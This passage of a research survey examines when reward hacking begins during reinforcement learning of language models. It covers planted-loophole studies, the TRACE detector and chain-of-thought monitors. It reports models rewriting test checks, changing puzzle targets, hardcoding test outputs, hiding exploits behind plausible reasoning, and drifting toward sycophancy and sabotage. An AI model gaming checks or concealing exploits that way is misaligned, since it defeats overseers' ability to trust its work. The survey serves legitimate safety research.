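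*PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has one file per optimizer update, and each line holds a prompt, a response and a reward. The rollouts come from agents, models that act over several turns. One run trained Olmo-3-7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Two others trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions with a search tool, one with a reward for the outcome alone and one with a method that also scores individual turns. If an odd behavior earned reward in only one of the two search runs, the training method might be the cause, although a single run of each is weak evidence. The ALFWorld rollouts are harder to regrade because the agent's actions have to be replayed in the game.

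Nobody seems to have tried to date an exploit by regrading either of the two datasets that include text. A reader could start by drawing a few hundred rewarded answers from the first and last steps of each run, shuffling them, and having someone judge them without knowing which step each came from.

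## Runs with a planted loophole

Regrading can suggest a date for an exploit, but in an ordinary run nothing confirms that the date is right. Researchers can get around this by building a loophole into the training environment on purpose. They know what using it looks like, so a program can count the exploit in every rollout, and the count gives a true onset. They can then test other evidence against that onset. If the count starts to rise at step 200 and the length curve doesn't move until step 280, length is a late signal in that run. (The coding tasks on which Deng and colleagues measured how much onset varies between reruns were of this kind.)

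### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine a few given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one short Python file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and another with the function that checks the expression. The model returns edited versions of both files. It can fill in the slot with a correct expression, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the check so that it always returns True.

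The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The model trains on the proxy reward and a basic format reward, and the true reward is used only for measurement. Checking arithmetic takes little compute, so every rollout can have an exact label.

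Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The other six models improved at the puzzle itself. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. As is common, they had kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had used when it couldn't find an answer.

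After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then pushed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to peak hacking rates of 80 to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The paper puts the onset within the first 100 steps for all the fine-tuned models, which can't be right for Llama-3.1-8B. The published curves are also rolling averages, which would blur the exact step of onset.

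Two further experiments show that the few hacks in the fine-tuning data mattered. When the researchers removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78. They also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. The sharp rise in hacking came later with 5% than with 10 or 20%.

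The history of a model also affected which exploit it used. At a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | Training | Answers that hack | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | fine-tuning, then RL | 85.0% | rewrites the check |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | RL only | 60.0% | changes the target |

In one puzzle, the 3B model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried several sums, got 175 from the last one, and set the target to 175. Each model used its own method in nearly all of its hacks. A search for altered test files would have caught practically every hack by the 7B model and none by the 3B model. (With greedy decoding, the 7B model's rate was 96.3%.)

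The researchers then tested whether hacking carried over to HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two sets of ordinary programming problems. They showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether a solution copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed value to pass them. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to good (kappa 0.60 to 0.81).

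The table gives hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCode, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.03 (untrained) | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 (untrained) | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.03 (after fine-tuning) | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On HumanEval, the models hardcoded expected outputs, which they had not learned to do from the puzzle. For example, one solution returned 6 if the input was the list from the first visible test.

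The public release includes the environment and the scripts that generated the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't list checkpoints or rollouts. Each experiment took at most 60 hours on two GPUs, so an outsider could rerun one, save every rollout, and use them to test a method for finding when exploits begin.

### Renaming the trains

The puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* come from SLR-Bench, a set of logic problems about trains. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or not. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original verifier checks only whether the answer reproduces the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, as in "train0 is eastbound".

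Some answers put the list in the form of a general rule. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other cars identified by name. The rule applies only to those particular cars.

The researchers detect this with Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. A program renames every train and car, leaves colors and other properties unchanged, and checks the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The test needs only the text of the answer and the problem, so anyone with saved rollouts could apply it to a whole run afterwards.

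They ran 1,000 problems of increasing difficulty on finished models and counted the answers that passed the first check and failed the second:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | presumably | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 368 |
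| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | yes | 0 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | no | 0 |
| GPT-4o and four other OpenAI chat models | presumably not | 0 |

The paper concludes that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. The zeros at the bottom make that a reasonable reading, but both Olmo 3 models were also trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. The training methods attributed to OpenAI's models are a guess. The Ministral models wrote valid syntax only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass either check. GPT-5 mini went from 0 to 83 when only its allowed thinking time changed.

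The comparison between the two 32B Olmo models is more informative, because version 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer. The rise from 0 to 13 is too large to be sampling noise, although a rate of 1.3% is still low. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison on tasks with tools and finds substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3. But those two models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on examples.

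The best evidence comes from two training runs of about 500 steps, both starting from Olmo-3-7B-Think after preference tuning but before reinforcement learning. The first run used the original verifier for reward, and the second used the stricter verifier that renames the objects. In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until around step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the stricter one leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run the two scores stayed together throughout, so the flaw in the original verifier caused the gap.

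The first shortcuts probably appeared before the curves visibly separated. If a correct answer earns the full 10 points, a shortcut in 1% of answers opens a gap of only 0.1, which is hard to see on such a plot. The rollouts would show the shortcut much sooner. There was only one run of each kind, and the reruns by Deng and colleagues suggest that another seed could easily shift the onset by 50 steps or more.

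### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Both of these studies have a true score to compare with the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the flawed reward. The method assumes that a model will use a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem. A model that uses a loophole should therefore be able to earn the reward after very little of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the answer.

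Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Take a finished answer and cut its chain of thought at several points, for example after 20%, 40% and 60% of its length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning section and make the model answer at once. For mathematics they sampled five such answers.
3. Score these answers with the training verifier and average the rewards at each cut.
4. Plot the averages against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

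Here are two imaginary answers, both of which earn the reward in the end:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Hack | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The average score of the starting model serves as the threshold, and anything above it counts as a hack.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in mathematics problems. In one, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the verifier accepted any negative number. For code, they either put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or rewarded any program that contained the word "else".

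The hacking models often produced reasoning that concealed the exploit. One calculated the answer to a problem about arranging books as 57,600 × 2 = 115,200, then wrote −115,200. Others did plausible algebra, arrived at the wrong number and "corrected" it to the one in the prompt.

Most of the runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The TRACE score rose sharply once the model started to hack, but stayed flat in a matching run without the loophole. Reasoning length and drift from the starting model changed in much the same way in both runs, so a length curve was no help in finding this known exploit. With GRPO, the hacking model's TRACE score also rose, while the honest model's fell, which made the two easier to tell apart.

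They compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed signs of hacking. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of hacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On mathematics with the hidden answer, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the monitor (Qwen2.5-72B) leveled off around 0.7. On code with the solution in the prompt, TRACE stayed around 0.6, while a 32B monitor stayed below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8 once hacking appeared.

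These figures don't measure how well TRACE would date the onset of hacking. In the mathematics comparison with the hidden answer, the evaluation began only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken the honest model's. In the code comparison, the model was already hacking at the earliest checkpoint. Detection is also harder near onset because hacks are rare. A detector that finds 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers has an F1 of 0.92 if half the answers are hacks. If only 1% are, its F1 drops to 0.26 because most of the answers it flags are honest.

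The method also has known failure cases:

- One 1.5B model learned to skip its reasoning altogether when any program with "else" earned the reward, so there was nothing to cut.
- On multiple-choice questions and knights-and-knaves puzzles, the model may do well by guessing among a few possible answers. Its written reasoning then matters less from the start.
- A model that knows the answer early but keeps writing gets a high score without any loophole. A run that rewards a target length, as INTELLECT-2 did, might therefore cause a false alarm.
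- If the starting model already hacks, the threshold is too high.

To apply TRACE to a run, outsiders need the weights from each step and not just saved rollouts, because the model has to continue from every cut. They can use it without knowing the loophole in advance. In one test, the researchers sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it correctly identified the disguised problem number.

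### Open coding runs with saved checkpoints

The closest thing to a public archive of a run with a known onset comes from the UK AI Security Institute. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems that allowed three hacks. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report. They have published the environments, numbered checkpoints and some of the rollouts. Their training code depends on internal systems, but they provide the settings and a guide for repeating the runs with public software.

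The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them, but nearly all the models learned to use them anyway. In others, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them. With this second method, both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

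In several of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then learned to hack again. They have no explanation for this. A binary search over checkpoints could give the wrong date for the onset of hacking in such a run. They also saw Olmo models hack while the models' reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, though they tested the effect in only a couple of comparisons. Someone looking for the first mention of a hack in the chain of thought would date the onset too late or miss it.

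*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies the same principle as Countdown-Code to four open models. A leaky evaluator provides the training reward, and a strict one only audits the results. The study counts each type of hack separately. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) releases 331 hackable environments copied from popular benchmarks, with 3,632 recorded exploits. These records don't follow a model through training, so they can't show when exploits begin, but they could still supply realistic test cases for a detector.

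### What onset says about motive

A model that has only learned a habit of exploiting one loophole should not try others, but a model with a general drive for high scores should. *Countdown-Code* found hacks of a new type on HumanEval and argues that the models generalize a disposition to exploit proxy rewards. The transfer is consistent with that explanation and with several less dramatic ones.

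The HumanEval prompt closely resembles the training prompt. It again contains two files, a request for edited versions of both, and a statement that reward depends on the test passing. The model may have learned what to do with prompts that look like this. It may also be following the literal instruction to make the test pass.

The model may also have got worse at honest programming. Hacks are counted as a share of passing solutions, so the share rises if honest solutions become rarer. This can't explain the whole increase, because for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to go from 0.03 to 0.38 with no additional hacks, its honest passes would have had to fall by about 95%. But the true reward on the puzzle did fall when this model began to hack, so some loss of ability is plausible.

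Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions also contributed to hacking on HumanEval, which rose after that stage in all three models. Reinforcement learning added to it. When the researchers reduced the reward for hacks on the puzzle but kept the fine-tuning the same, the hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 0.38 to as low as 0.15.

Other results from the same study look more like habit. Changing the target works only if the model can do the sum correctly, while rewriting the check always works. A model that maximized reward would therefore rewrite the check, but the 3B model never did, though it may never have come across that option. In another experiment, a sentence in the training prompt described the loophole, and two models learned to use it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, hacking almost disappeared even though the files could still be edited, so the exploit seems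 to have depended on the cue for those models.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, helps distinguish a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them. The group fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit in coding problems and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%. The training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that a reward would have the same effect.

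Transfer can also reflect a skill. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find loopholes in sets of rules. The best checkpoint trained only on historical regulations did over 15 points better on two sets of planted loopholes than models trained on those sets directly. Practice at reading rules closely might explain that without any change in what the model is after. (Picking the best checkpoint also flatters the result.)

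Some of the reported transfer extends well beyond code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model on code gaming alone raised sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, while training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Prompt similarity does not easily explain this transfer. A drive for approval or reward could explain it, but so could a general loss of what earlier training had taught the model about honesty.

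Golechha and colleagues also tested whether models that learn to hack misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotage, as Anthropic researchers had reported for models trained in the company's own environments. The open models did so only inconsistently. Most of the effect came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which two runs of the same 7B recipe scored 65% and 39%. In the 32B Olmo model, the invented documents had raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. A later study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports hacking without such severe effects.

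Even a consistent result would be weak evidence of a drive for reward, since it isn't obvious what reward a model would gain by framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This change in how the model represents itself could lead it to exploit new loopholes even if it has no interest in reward. They also suspect that three hacks were few enough to memorize, and that a greater variety might force the model to learn a more general way of seeking reward.

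Saved checkpoints could help show whether hacking on HumanEval begins before, after or at the same time as hacking on the puzzle. *Countdown-Code* doesn't establish this order because it measured transfer at only three stages. ImpossibleBench would be a good test for checkpoints from before and after hacking begins, because its tests contradict the task and a model can pass them only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses it to test GPT-OSS-20B before and after training on hackable code.

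A researcher could also test why a model hacks by varying the stated reward for the exploit. One version of the prompt could say that altered tests earn full marks, and another that they earn nothing. A model that hacks out of habit should do it about equally often in both versions, while one that hacks for reward should stop in the second. A model that just follows instructions more closely might also stop, so no single test of this kind would settle the question.

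### Easier to find, easier to detect

Designers usually plant loopholes that a model can find within an affordable run. In one experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the answer hidden in the prompt with a calculation, such as "3×3+3" for 12. With the plain answer, the reward was close to its maximum within a few steps. With calculations of one, two or three stages, the model took progressively longer to reach that level, but it always did. The onset in a planted run therefore depends partly on how the loophole was designed, and is little guide to when a model would start exploiting an accidental flaw.

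Planting a loophole doesn't guarantee that a model will exploit it. EleutherAI put hints about the exploits in its problem descriptions, but its Qwen3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which flaws in a model-based verifier a model will find during a run, and reports that both the verifier's acceptance rate for a trick and how readily the model produces it matter. In 5 of its 12 main runs, the trick that won was highest on neither measure. This makes sense if the outcome depends on how often a trick earns a reward. For example, a trick that the verifier accepts 30% of the time and the model writes in 0.05% of answers earns a reward in 0.015% of answers, while one accepted 60% of the time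 but written in only 0.01% earns a reward in 0.006%. An accidental flaw that the model rarely triggers could go unexploited for a whole run or until very late in it.

Planted exploits, such as a rewritten test or a program stuffed with "else", also tend to be easy to recognize, and the researchers know to look for them. Accidental exploits can resemble ordinary work. In the report on Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent repairing a program looked for a more recent fix by installing a particular version of the package and reading its source code. A human programmer might do the same, but if that version already contains the repair, the agent has found the solution without working it out. A rule that counted every such installation as an exploit would also flag many legitimate repairs.

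*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* also found that the share of flaws discovered leveled off early in runs with planted loopholes, once the model had found them, but that under realistic regulations the model kept adapting as the researchers closed each loophole. A run with realistic regulations might therefore have several onsets, and a detector tuned to the first exploit could miss the next.

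A method that fails on a planted loophole is therefore unlikely to do better on an accidental one, but even a successful method still needs to be tested on a run like that of Huang and colleagues, where a lone bracket unintentionally earned the reward.
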